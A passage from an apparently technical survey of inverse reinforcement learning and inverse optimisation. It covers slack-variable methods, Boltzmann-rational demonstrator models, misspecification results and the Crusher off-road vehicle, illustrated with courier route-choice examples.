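The long path also damages what the method learns from good paths. If the reward of a road cell is fixed at −1, another demonstration that follows 14 cells of road instead of crossing 10 cells of grass is optimal only if w is −1.4 or lower. Above that value, the road demonstration pulls w down with strength 10, while each long field crossing pulls it up with strength 2. A single field crossing is enough to raise w to −1.4, where road and grass tie. With more than five field crossings for each road demonstration, w rises to zero and the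 planner cuts across the grass.

Ratliff and colleagues show the same effect with two example paths, one of them unachievable. Fitting that path lowered the penalty on grass, and the planner then failed to reproduce the other path, which it could otherwise have matched.

The path model of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits w so that the expected path length is 12, which need not push the penalty to zero. Suppose the field has one path of 10 cells, ten paths of 12 cells and a hundred paths of 14 cells. At β = 1, the model settles at w = −1.15, where the three lengths are equally likely and average 12. A planner that uses this reward still takes the shortest path.

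But the path model gets this answer by treating a habit as randomness. The person used 12 cells every time, but the model predicts 12 cells only a third of the time. w also depends on how many paths of each length the map contains. If there were as many 10-cell paths as 14-cell paths, the model would learn w = 0, just as slack does.

### Normalised updates and corridors

The first repair in *Learning to Search* normalises the visit counts used in the update. The standard update subtracts the planned path's visits to each kind of terrain from the demonstration's visits. The normalised version first divides each path's counts by a measure of their size, which in the simplest form, L1, is the path's length.

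The normalised difference for the field crossing is 12/12 − 10/10 = 0, so the long path no longer affects w. The difference for the road demonstration is 14/14 = 1 for road and −10/10 = −1 for grass, so the update still lowers the reward for grass. Long field crossings can no longer cancel the road demonstration's effect on w, however many there are.

The L1 form comes from earlier work by Silver and colleagues. *Learning to Search* instead divides by the square root of the sum of the squared counts, with similar results in practice. For this second form, Ratliff and colleagues prove that the new update always points partly in the same direction as the old one, unless the two paths' counts are proportional, in which case the new update is zero. The method no longer minimises total slack, since the field crossing still has a slack of −2w, which has no effect on the update.

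The second repair changes the constraint. It treats the demonstration as approximately right and compares the planner's path with the best path near the demonstration. "Near" can mean inside a corridor of fixed width, or within a small task loss. The slack becomes

max_y [R_w(y) + L(y_i, y)] − max_{y near y_i} R_w(y).

If the corridor around the 12-cell path contains a 10-cell path, the long crossing no longer pulls w towards zero. If the best path in the corridor has 11 cells, the pull is half as strong. Corridors also help when a person has drawn a path slightly too close to an obstacle. The researcher can make the corridor narrow where precision matters and wide elsewhere, or use separate corridors when two routes are equally good.

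This flexibility makes the objective non-convex. A maximum of linear functions is convex, but the difference between two such maxima need not be, so the updates can get stuck at a poor reward. Ratliff and colleagues say that one can construct such cases with a single path, but that every local minimum they reached with more than a few examples was satisfactory. A corridor can also be so wide that it contains every sensible route. Almost any reward then satisfies the constraint, and the learner gets no information from the demonstration.

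Both repairs were tested on paths that people drew over satellite images. The validation loss measured how far the planner strayed from held-out paths, on a scale from 0 to 1. Normalised updates gave a lower loss than ordinary ones, and corridors also lowered the loss if they were not too wide. These results appear only as graphs, but they are the most direct evidence that slack alone was not handling people's errors well.

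### Results on the Crusher vehicle

The repaired method went into regular use on Crusher, a six-wheeled autonomous vehicle for rough terrain. Crusher planned long routes using a map of penalties computed from satellite images and aerial laser scans. Engineers had previously tuned these maps by hand, which usually took several days per site.

Ratliff and colleagues compared a learned map with a hand-tuned one for one area of about 60 square kilometres. A team member who had not worked directly on either kind of map drew the validation paths. The average validation loss was 0.551 for the learned map and 0.675 for the hand-tuned one.

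They also drove the same course with different maps at two test sites. Crusher's onboard sensors, which capture the ground in much finer detail than the overhead data, estimated the risk of the terrain it crossed.

| Test | Map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
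| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly farther but faster, and its total risk was 23% lower in the first test and 15% lower in the second. Learned maps became the default in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher drove more than 600 km with them in tests that the programme's sponsor monitored.

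This is unusually strong practical evidence for a method of learning rewards. It is weaker evidence for slack, because the comparison was with engineers' judgement and the learned maps combined slack with normalised updates, corridors and nonlinear rewards. Only the validation graphs show the effect of the repairs separately.

### Task losses, units and λ

Slack can also go wrong with a careful demonstrator if the researcher chooses the task loss badly. Suppose two 15-segment roads are equally good and share no segments, and a courier always takes the first out of habit. If the task loss counts segments, the first road must earn 15 more reward than the second. If the roads differ only in that trees line the first, the method can meet this requirement only by giving trees a high reward. The robot would then take detours to drive past trees. If the courier used both roads equally often, the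 two opposing requirements would cancel out.

Ratliff and colleagues had to avoid this kind of error when they taught a three-fingered robot hand to grasp objects. Because the hand is symmetric, two very different sets of joint settings can produce the same grasp with the fingers swapped. A task loss based on joint settings would have required a large margin between these equivalent grasps, so they matched the fingertips of the two grasps in whichever order made the distances smallest.

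A researcher can also use the task loss to mark certain choices as poor, as Ratliff and colleagues suggest in the original paper on maximum margin planning. This forces the method to keep a large margin against those choices. It helps if the researcher is right, but marking a good choice as poor works like a systematic mistake in the demonstrations.

Preferring small weights makes the learned reward depend on the units of measurement, and the effect can be large. Suppose the demonstrated route is 1 km shorter than its only rival and has one fewer toll, and the required margin is 1. The smallest weights that meet the margin are 0.5 for each kilometre saved and 0.5 for each toll avoided, so avoiding a toll is worth a kilometre of driving. If we record distance in units of 100 metres instead, the differences become 10 and 1, and the smallest weights become 10/101 and 1/101. Avoiding a toll is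 then worth only 10 metres of driving.

*Learning to Search* remedies this in one version of its algorithm, which fits a linear regression to the suggested changes in reward at each update. The regression rescales the features so that their units cancel out. The likelihood in a Boltzmann model doesn't depend on units either, but a Gaussian prior on the weights makes the result depend on them again.

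Changing λ does not correct the error caused by an unachievable demonstration. The long field crossing and the regularisation both pull the reward for grass towards zero, so a larger λ makes the error worse, and a smaller one does not reduce the field crossing's effect. Researchers usually choose λ by testing how well the learned reward predicts held-out demonstrations. If the same people drew those demonstrations, the same habits probably appear in them, and the test will favour a λ that reproduces those habits.

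Ratliff and colleagues suggest shrinking the weights towards a prior guess instead of towards zero, which would keep the grass penalty near a sensible value. *Learning to Search* drops the explicit penalty and limits the complexity of the reward by stopping the updates early, so the number of updates plays the role of λ.

### Outliers under squared slack

Squared slack gives more influence to demonstrations that miss their margins by more, so a single bad demonstration can have a large effect on the weights. With linear slack, a demonstration's influence depends only on the difference in features between its path and the path it is compared with, however large its slack becomes.

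Suppose a courier chooses a road that saves one minute on each of 99 days. On the hundredth day, a GPS error makes it look as if the courier chose a road that wasted 20 minutes. Let w be the reward for a minute saved and let the margin be 1. The slack is max(0, 1 − w) on an ordinary day and max(0, 1 + 20w) on the day with the error.

Without regularisation, linear slack gives w = 1, the same as without the error, because the 99 ordinary days pull w up with a total strength of 99 and the error pulls it down with a strength of only 20. Squared slack gives w = 0.16, so one wrong record in a hundred removes most of the learned reward. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives w = 1.37. The error's pull is also limited in this model, because the probability of the unlikely choice cannot fall below zero.

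The limit on linear slack's pull depends on how accurate the features are. If the GPS error made the courier appear to waste 100 minutes, that day's pull would be 100, more than the other 99 days combined, and linear slack would fail too.

Squared slack's sensitivity helps it reflect how often a courier takes each of two roads, but also makes it work worse on records with gross errors.

### Estimates that stay wrong with unlimited data

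Inverse optimisation, a problem studied in operations research, is very close to inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers observe someone's decisions, assume each decision solves an optimisation problem, and estimate the unknown parameters of that problem. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true parameters as the data grow.

*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) proves that neither of two estimators that minimise slack is consistent in general. Both use conditions that an optimal decision must satisfy, and add slack variables so that noisy decisions can violate them. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd proposed one in 2011, and Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis proposed the other, which uses a condition called a variational inequality.

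The result holds even under favourable conditions, where the optimisation problem and the set of possible parameters are both convex. Each recorded decision is the optimal one plus noise that averages to zero, has finite variance and is independent of the situation. Different parameters lead to different decisions in at least some situations, and the best decision is almost always unique.

The proof is a counterexample. Someone chooses a number x between 0 and 10 to maximise (θ + u)x − x². The observer knows u, which is equally likely to be 0 or 20, and has to estimate θ, whose true value is 10. The best choice is 5 when u = 0. When u = 20, it is 10, because the unconstrained optimum of 15 is above the limit. Each recorded choice is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. As the data grow, the variational-inequality estimator converges to 9.84 and the other estimator to 6.59.

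The limit at 10 causes the error in the variational-inequality estimator. The records with u = 0 would give exactly θ = 10 on their own. When u = 20, a record of 9 looks like a decision to stop short of the limit, which is evidence for a smaller θ. A record of 11 lies beyond the limit and has zero slack for every θ above 2, so only half of the symmetric noise affects the estimate.

Aswani and colleagues explain that these estimators minimise how suboptimal the recorded decisions look, even though the noise changed the decisions. This matters most when the best decision lies on a boundary, as it almost always does in a linear problem. In a simulated linear problem with a true θ of 1, increasing the number of observations from 10 to 1,000 reduced the average error of the variational-inequality estimator only from 0.56 to 0.48, while the error of their own method fell from 0.26 to 0.0009.

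The linear case is the closest to maximum margin planning. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, point out that with a linear objective the variational-inequality slack is the suboptimality loss, which is the regret of the recorded decision under the candidate reward. This is the slack in maximum margin planning without the task loss. They add that nobody knows whether minimising it keeps the resulting decisions close to the right ones.

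The proof does not carry over directly to maximum margin planning, which adds a task loss. The proof also assumes noise that averages zero, which suits a faulty sensor better than a courier who takes wrong turns. If road A is always the best choice, every mistake is a choice of road B, so the errors do not average zero. According to *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026), when every recorded decision is one the person could actually have made, the average record converges to something other than the best decision, and a distance-based estimate may also fail to converge to it. A method that is consistent under zero-average noise can therefore lose that guarantee when the errors are real mistakes.

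### Alternatives to minimising slack

Aswani and colleagues instead minimise the squared distance between each recorded decision and the decision that the estimated parameters predict. This estimator is consistent under their conditions, but computing it is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. One of their algorithms tries parameter values on a grid, which is practical for at most four or five parameters. The other averages decisions from similar situations, then finds the parameters under which the averaged decisions are least suboptimal. This second algorithm still minimises slack, but it is consistent because the averaging removes the noise first.

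The grid method was tested on thermostat settings from a university building in Berkeley, where it predicted how people trade comfort against energy use. With 1,000 training records, its squared prediction error was 1.31, compared with 2.21 and 2.22 for the two slack estimators. Slack sometimes did better with little data. In a simulation where the assumed model was wrong, one slack estimator predicted slightly better than the grid method from 10 observations, but the grid method was clearly better with 1,000.

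The best penalty may depend on where the error enters. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026) distinguish noise in the recorded decision from noise in the objective the person is pursuing. They match the first with the distance between decisions and the second with the suboptimality loss. A courier whose impression of the traffic varies from day to day shows the second kind of noise, which is also close to the economists' account of Boltzmann choice. For both kinds, they replace the penalty with a full probability model and prove that the posterior concentrates on the true parameters under standard assumptions.

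A test with noise in the objective supports using slack with a margin. In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) add a distance between decisions to the suboptimality loss. This augmented suboptimality loss has the same form as slack in maximum margin planning, and they show that the two methods coincide for certain choices of distance, features and regularisation. In their experiment, a simulated expert made ten yes-or-no decisions at a time with random noise in the objective, so probably no single set of weights explained all 100 training examples.

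The augmented loss recovered the true weights better than the plain suboptimality loss and produced decisions closer to the best ones. It also beat a loss based on the distance between predicted and recorded decisions, which took 6,192 seconds to compute, compared with 241 for the augmented loss. A consistent method can therefore do worse than slack on a small data set with a different kind of noise. The comparison with the plain loss does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the plain loss also had no regularisation and used a different rule to exclude the trivial reward.

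Li and colleagues instead smooth the decision problem by subtracting a term, such as the squared size of the decision, from the reward. They then measure suboptimality in the smoothed problem. The best decision now changes gradually with the weights, and the resulting penalty limits how far decisions can be from the right ones. If the smoothing term rewards entropy in a choice among options, the penalty becomes the negative log-probability under the Boltzmann model, divided by β. In simulations and tests on real data, the smoothed penalty gave more accurate parameters and better decisions than existing methods. Their main analysis again assumes noise that averages to zero.

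Other researchers have changed what the learner has to achieve. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) compares the learner's decisions with the demonstrator's under the true reward, round by round. A simple algorithm's bound on the learner's total shortfall grows in proportion to the demonstrator's total suboptimality, but a more suitable algorithm's bound grows with the square root of that suboptimality. With the second algorithm, the learner's average shortfall tends to zero if the demonstrator's mistakes have a steady average size. The learner ends up at least about as good as the demonstrator, but is not guaranteed to do better.

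When the demonstrator is suboptimal, even the true weights have a positive suboptimality loss, so a method that minimises this loss may select false weights that make the demonstrator's mistakes look optimal. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) proposes a loss for learning weights whose best decisions do better than the demonstrator's, without requiring the demonstrator's decisions to look optimal.

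## What goes wrong when demonstrators are not Boltzmann-rational?

A wrong value of β is often harmless, but if the demonstrator makes systematic mistakes, a Boltzmann model can learn the opposite of what they want. Slack-variable methods fail on the same mistakes. With either method, the learned reward may fit the demonstrations almost perfectly, so the observer needs outside information to notice the problem.

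### When a wrong β matters

For one demonstrator, a wrong β only rescales the learned weights, but this can do harm if their size is limited. Suppose a courier with β = 5 loses 0.28 of reward on a toll and 0.92 on a hill, and so avoids tolls 80% of the time and hills 99% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 needs weights of −1.39 and −4.60 to match these frequencies. If the observer also restricts weights to between −1 and 1, both weights become −1, and the observer treats a toll as being as bad as a hill. A prior centred on zero has a similar but milder effect, because it shrinks the large weights that a low assumed β requires.

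β also affects how confident the observer should be when the size of the reward is known. Suppose w is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the courier takes road A on six days out of ten. The posterior probability that A is the better road is 73% if the observer assumes β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 3. All three observers favour A, but a robot that asks for help when it is unsure might ask in the first case and not in the last.

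An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the loss from assuming the wrong β when the rescaled weights stay within the learner's size limit. If the expert's true rationality is β_E and the learner assumes β, the loss from a small mismatch is at most proportional to (β_E/β − 1)², so doubling the error from 10% to 20% quadruples the bound. The loss includes an entropy bonus, so an expert can lose value by being more or less random than the learner expects, even if the best action stays the same.

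### Care that differs between features

Using a single β means assuming that the demonstrator is equally careful about everything. Suppose a courier cares equally about avoiding tolls and avoiding hills, with a true weight of 1 for each. Toll signs are easy to see, so the courier's choices about tolls have β = 3. Hills are harder to judge in advance, so choices about hills have β = 0.5. The courier then avoids tolls 95% of the time and hills 62% of the time.

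An observer who assumes β = 1 for both kinds of choice recovers a weight of 3 for tolls and 0.5 for hills, so the robot would drive over five hills to avoid one toll. If the two kinds of choice are equally common, linear slack with λ = 0.1 gives both features a weight of 1.

| True weights (toll, hill) | Boltzmann model, β = 1 | Linear slack, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

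When hills are twice as bad as tolls, both methods are wrong. The Boltzmann error is worse here because it ranks tolls as worse than hills.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a model with a separate β for each feature. Their example is a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. With feature k's rationality written as β_k, the probability of a path y is proportional to

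exp(Σ_k β_k w_k f_k(y)).

We can therefore learn only the products β_k w_k from the demonstrations. If the product for the laptop is close to zero, either the person does not care about the laptop or the person cares but was not paying attention to it. We cannot determine which from more demonstrations of the same kind.

In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation for simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore the feature. After a language model removes features that people are unlikely to care about, the robot names the features that the person seems to have neglected and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. When it learns the reward, it assumes a high β for the named features in the new demonstrations and a low β for them in the old ones.

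In simulation, this worked better than asking about features at random. The simulated people gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then up to five more at the robot's request. Demonstrations that ignored height above the table were often still good, because attending to the other three features tended to keep the cup low.

Another experiment used a real robot arm and 12 participants. Naming the neglected feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average. Requests without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and requests after the robot had shown its current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The effects are small but statistically distinguishable. In the main comparison, only the demonstrations that followed an explanation received the special β values, so part of the gain may come from the weighting. The explanations also always named the right feature, which a robot could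 not guarantee in practice.

### The bridge that was open all along

Suppose a courier has read an old notice, wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, and takes the detour on all 20 recorded days. Let w be the reward of crossing the bridge minus the reward of the detour, with a true value of 1.

Each day on the detour requires w ≤ −1 to meet a margin of 1, so linear slack with light regularisation learns w = −1, with zero slack every day. The Boltzmann likelihood keeps rising as w falls. If a prior stops w at −3, the model gives the detour a probability of 95% each day. Both methods infer that the courier dislikes the bridge, so a robot using either learned reward will avoid the bridge even when it knows the bridge is open.

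The Boltzmann model appears to fit the courier with the false belief better than one who only makes occasional slips. For a courier who takes the better road 80% of the time, the best Boltzmann model gives each day's choice an average probability of about 61% (a geometric mean), and some slack always remains. An observer who used slack or likelihood to screen out unreliable demonstrators would keep the courier with the false belief and reject the one who occasionally slips.

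The record can reveal the problem if the same features affect other choices. Suppose the detour is 3 km longer than the bridge and the reward depends only on distance. On 80 other trips, the courier always chooses a road that is 3 km shorter than the alternative. The 20 detours conflict with those trips, so both methods fit poorly on exactly those 20 days. The overall error rate would be 20%, but sorting the mistakes by location would show that they all happen at the bridge.

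If the observer had known that the courier believed there was only one road, it would have learned nothing about w from the 20 detours, because the courier would have taken that road whatever the reward was. Researchers call a mistake about the available options a misspecified choice set. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic for reward inference.

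An observer may not need to model the error exactly. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in random decision problems and simulated driving, assuming Boltzmann choice for a short-sighted demonstrator led to very poor reward estimates. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still gave much better estimates than the Boltzmann assumption. This suggests that even a rough guess about which roads the courier thinks are closed may be useful. The observer still needs a reason beyond the detours to suspect false beliefs, because a dislike of the bridge would explain the detours equally well.

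### Which mistakes leave the best policy unchanged

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask exactly which departures from an assumed model of the demonstrator are harmless. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and therefore knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The observer then chooses a reward that would produce this policy under the assumed model. The learned reward meets their weaker standard for success if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard if it also ranks all policies in the same order.

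| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No misspecification tolerated | Not guaranteed even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann action model | Tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Tolerates only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description known | Tolerates only a wrong entropy weight, which plays the role of 1/β |

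The weaker guarantee for the Boltzmann model requires only that the best action have the highest probability in each state. The other probabilities can follow any pattern. A courier who takes the best of three roads on 40% of days and each of the others on 30% meets this condition, although slack with equal task losses would learn that all three are equally good. The courier at the bridge does not meet it, because the best action there has the lowest probability.

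The Boltzmann model can find the best action even if it describes the demonstrator's mistakes incorrectly, but it may then get the relative sizes of the rewards wrong.

A demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model may often take a suboptimal action, because the model favors actions that lead to many reasonable continuations. Skalse and Abate conclude that this model's tolerance is between that of the optimality model and that of the Boltzmann model.

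These guarantees hold only if some reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly. Such a reward exists for any policy that takes every action with nonzero probability, provided each transition can have its own reward. When the reward must be a weighted sum of a few features, there is usually no exact match, and the theorems then do not show which reward an algorithm will choose.

### Small errors in the assumed world

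According to the same 2022 paper, none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer is wrong about the demonstrator's discount rate or the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate expected that a small mistake of this kind would usually leave the policies similar, but they left the question open.

Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in a learned reward by its STARC distance from the true reward. This distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. They prove that any error in the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of actions, however small, rules out a guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The discount-rate result requires actions to have some effect on what happens next. Both results apply to optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models of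 the demonstrator.

A small example illustrates the result for discounting. A traveller can go from the start straight to the goal, or visit a café on the way. Suppose the reward for reaching the café rises by 90 and the reward for leaving it falls by 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 at the start, so the two changes cancel and the traveller's behaviour stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later loss is worth 95, so visiting the café becomes less attractive by 5. An observer who assumes 0.9 cannot distinguish the original reward from the changed one, although the best route for a traveller whose true factor is 0.95 may differ between the two. Scaling up both changes can make the difference in value arbitrarily large.

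False beliefs about the effects of actions have a similar consequence. Suppose a robot that tries to move right on a slippery grid goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward gives 1 for all three outcomes, and another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they explain the same behaviour there. On dry ground, where the robot always moves straight, the first reward favours going right and the second discourages it.

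The 2024 paper also covers the case where the demonstrator's policy differs only slightly from the model's prediction. No model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1. At β = 1, a courier with w = 0.01 takes road A on 50.25% of days, and one with w = −0.01 takes it on 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

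A courier with w = 0.01 barely cares which road is better, so this example may seem unimportant. Requiring the whole reward function to have a fixed size does not rule out such cases, because most of that size can come from parts that do not affect any choice, such as a large constant, while the part that distinguishes A from B remains tiny. An observer who knows how much the choice between A and B matters can rule them out. At β = 1, the policies for w = 1 and w = −1 take A on 73% and 27% of days, so they are hard to confuse.

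These are all worst-case results, so one problematic pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if almost every other reward would be learned well. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that prior knowledge might exclude such pairs. A reward built from a few sensible features, such as tolls and distance, may be unable to represent a bonus of 90 at a café followed by a loss of 100.

### When the reward error stays bounded

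Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by making stronger assumptions. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the learned and true weights, and model error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed and actual choice probabilities agree and grows as they become more different.

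Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to problems with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator who is very close to the model in every state and under every reward, and who is most likely to take the recorded actions. The squared error in the learned reward is still more than half the largest possible value. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data set. For example, it might make a steering angle of 10.00 degrees very likely but not 10.01 degrees. They consider this kind of difference unlikely in practice.

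The positive result assumes that a unique set of weights best explains the data under the demonstrator's true policy. It also assumes that the log-probability of every action, under both the true and assumed policies, is strongly concave in the weights. Roughly, the log-probability must curve downwards at least as much as a fixed parabola, whose curvature is c. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

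The error is averaged over data sets, and the divergence is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, using the true weights. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so improving the demonstrator model is worthwhile even if it remains imperfect.

The bound grows as the constant c shrinks. For a courier with two roads and β = 1, the curvature at w is P(A) × P(B), which becomes small when the choice is nearly certain. If w can be anything from −3 to 3, c is at most 0.045, and the bound is at least 44 times the divergence.

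The courier at the bridge violates both assumptions. Because the courier takes the detour under every reward, no unique w best explains the detours under the true policy, and the log-probability is flat instead of curved. The bound therefore does not cover this example, where it would be most useful.

Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, and derived one bias from real human play. Small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour did not produce large errors in the learned reward. This is evidence that the worst case is uncommon in such tasks, but the experiments covered few kinds of mistake.

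Skalse and Abate criticise the assumptions and the measure of reward error. Many rewards usually explain the same behaviour, so the best weights are rarely unique. Squared distance can also be misleading, because doubling every weight gives a large distance without changing the best policy, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together. The two sets of results are compatible. The bound from Hong and colleagues is the better guide if the features are few, the recorded choices are enough to infer each weight, and the demonstrator's beliefs about the world are accurate. If those beliefs may be false, the warning from Skalse and Abate is more relevant.

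### A bias that more demonstrations cannot remove

For an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task, the appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ties the lasting bias to the cost of the expert's own mistakes. The result assumes that one nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour exactly in every training environment. After an initial period of data collection, the loss from using the learned reward is bounded, up to a constant factor, by

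a term that shrinks with more demonstrations + ε_mis.

Here ε_mis is the expert's largest loss in any training environment, measured under the true reward with the entropy bonus included. The learned reward therefore transfers about as well as the expert performs. This is reassuring if the expert's mistake causes only a small loss, but more demonstrations from the same expert do not reduce ε_mis.

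The proof requires the nearby reward to be within 1/(βBH(H + 1)) of the true one, where H is the number of steps in a demonstration and B is the largest size of a feature vector. The paper's experiments use β = 20, B = 1 and H = 100, which gives a distance of about 0.000005. The bound may hold for larger mistakes, but the theorem does not establish this. A courier who avoids an open bridge is making a far larger mistake than the theorem covers.

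### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear as the demonstrator gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards, and considers two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per step tends to zero. An observer can identify good actions by predicting that the learner's most recent action is the best. If the learner's total regret after T steps is at most f(T) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's predicted actions have a total regret of at most 1 + f(T). With several states, the observer remembers the last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

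An observer cannot tell from a no-regret learner's actions how much better the best action is. A learner who always takes road A has no regret whether A earns 1 and B earns 0 or both earn the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any prediction method, some no-regret learner makes the total error in the reward grow in proportion to T. Linear slack loses little in this setting because the actions don't reveal the strength of the preference.

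A Boltzmann learner chooses actions according to its current estimate of the rewards, with a fixed β that the observer knows. The estimate must approach the true reward quickly enough for its total error to grow more slowly than T. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and infers the reward whose Boltzmann probabilities match those frequencies. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error tends to zero.

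The proof covers only the period after the learner has tried every action, and it assumes that the observer knows the sum of the rewards, which sets their zero point. The bound weakens when some action is very rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a bound on the difference between the Boltzmann policies that the learned and true rewards imply.

Suppose a new courier with β = 1 chooses at random for 100 days and then discovers that A is better by 1. From then on, the courier takes A on 73% of days. After 1,000 days, the pooled frequencies give w = 0.89, and after 10,000 days they give 0.99. The early mistakes affect the estimate less over time because the courier corrected them. A courier who never checks whether the bridge is open loses 1 on every trip, so neither kind of learner describes that courier.

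### Sparse errors inside a Boltzmann model

If most records follow the Boltzmann model and a few are badly wrong, an observer can combine the model with slack variables. Zheng, Liu and Ni proposed giving each observation its own error variable in 2014, and Bukharin and colleagues used a similar idea for human preference data in 2024. The method favours explanations in which most error variables are zero, so researchers call these variables sparse.

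For the courier, let e_i be a temporary change in the reward of A on day i. At β = 1,

P(A on day i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w + e_i))).

The method fits w and all the e_i by minimising the negative log-probability of the record plus a penalty of ρ|e_i| for each day. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a Laplacian prior on the errors, centred on zero. Unlike the hinge loss, the model gives A and B probabilities that add up to one for any w and e_i.

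Let d_i be the reward of the road the courier took minus the reward of the other road, before adding the error. If ρ is between 0 and 1, some calculus gives the best size for the error variable as

|e_i| = max(0, m − d_i), where m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ).

This is the formula for slack in a choice between two roads, with a margin of m instead of 1. On a day that meets the margin, the error is zero and the ordinary Boltzmann model applies. On any other day, the error variable makes up the shortfall, with a penalty of ρ per unit. When ρ is 1 or more, every error is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model.

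The penalty on slack also limits the influence of a bad record. Suppose two roads differ by one minute and the courier takes the faster one on 800 days out of 1,000. Let w now be the reward for each minute saved, with a true value of 1.39. Suppose the data also include ten faulty GPS records, each showing the courier taking a road that wasted 20 minutes.

| Price of an error, ρ | Learned w, ordinary days only | Learned w, with ten GPS errors |
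|---|---|---|
| No error variables | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 2.94 | 2.20 |

The ten faulty records reduce the learned weight by 71% in the ordinary model, 44% at ρ = 0.5 and 25% at ρ = 0.2. But error variables also make the learned weight too large when the data are clean. At ρ = 0.5, the method assigns a nonzero error to every day on the slower road, so the error variables partly account for mistakes that the Boltzmann model already explained. A low ρ is worthwhile only if gross errors are a bigger problem than this distortion.

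Allowing sparse errors does not correct the result for the bridge. Keeping w at its true value of 1 would require an error variable on all 20 days, for a total penalty of 1.19 per day when ρ = 0.5. With w = −3 and no errors, the penalty is only 0.05 per day, so the method again learns that the courier dislikes the bridge.
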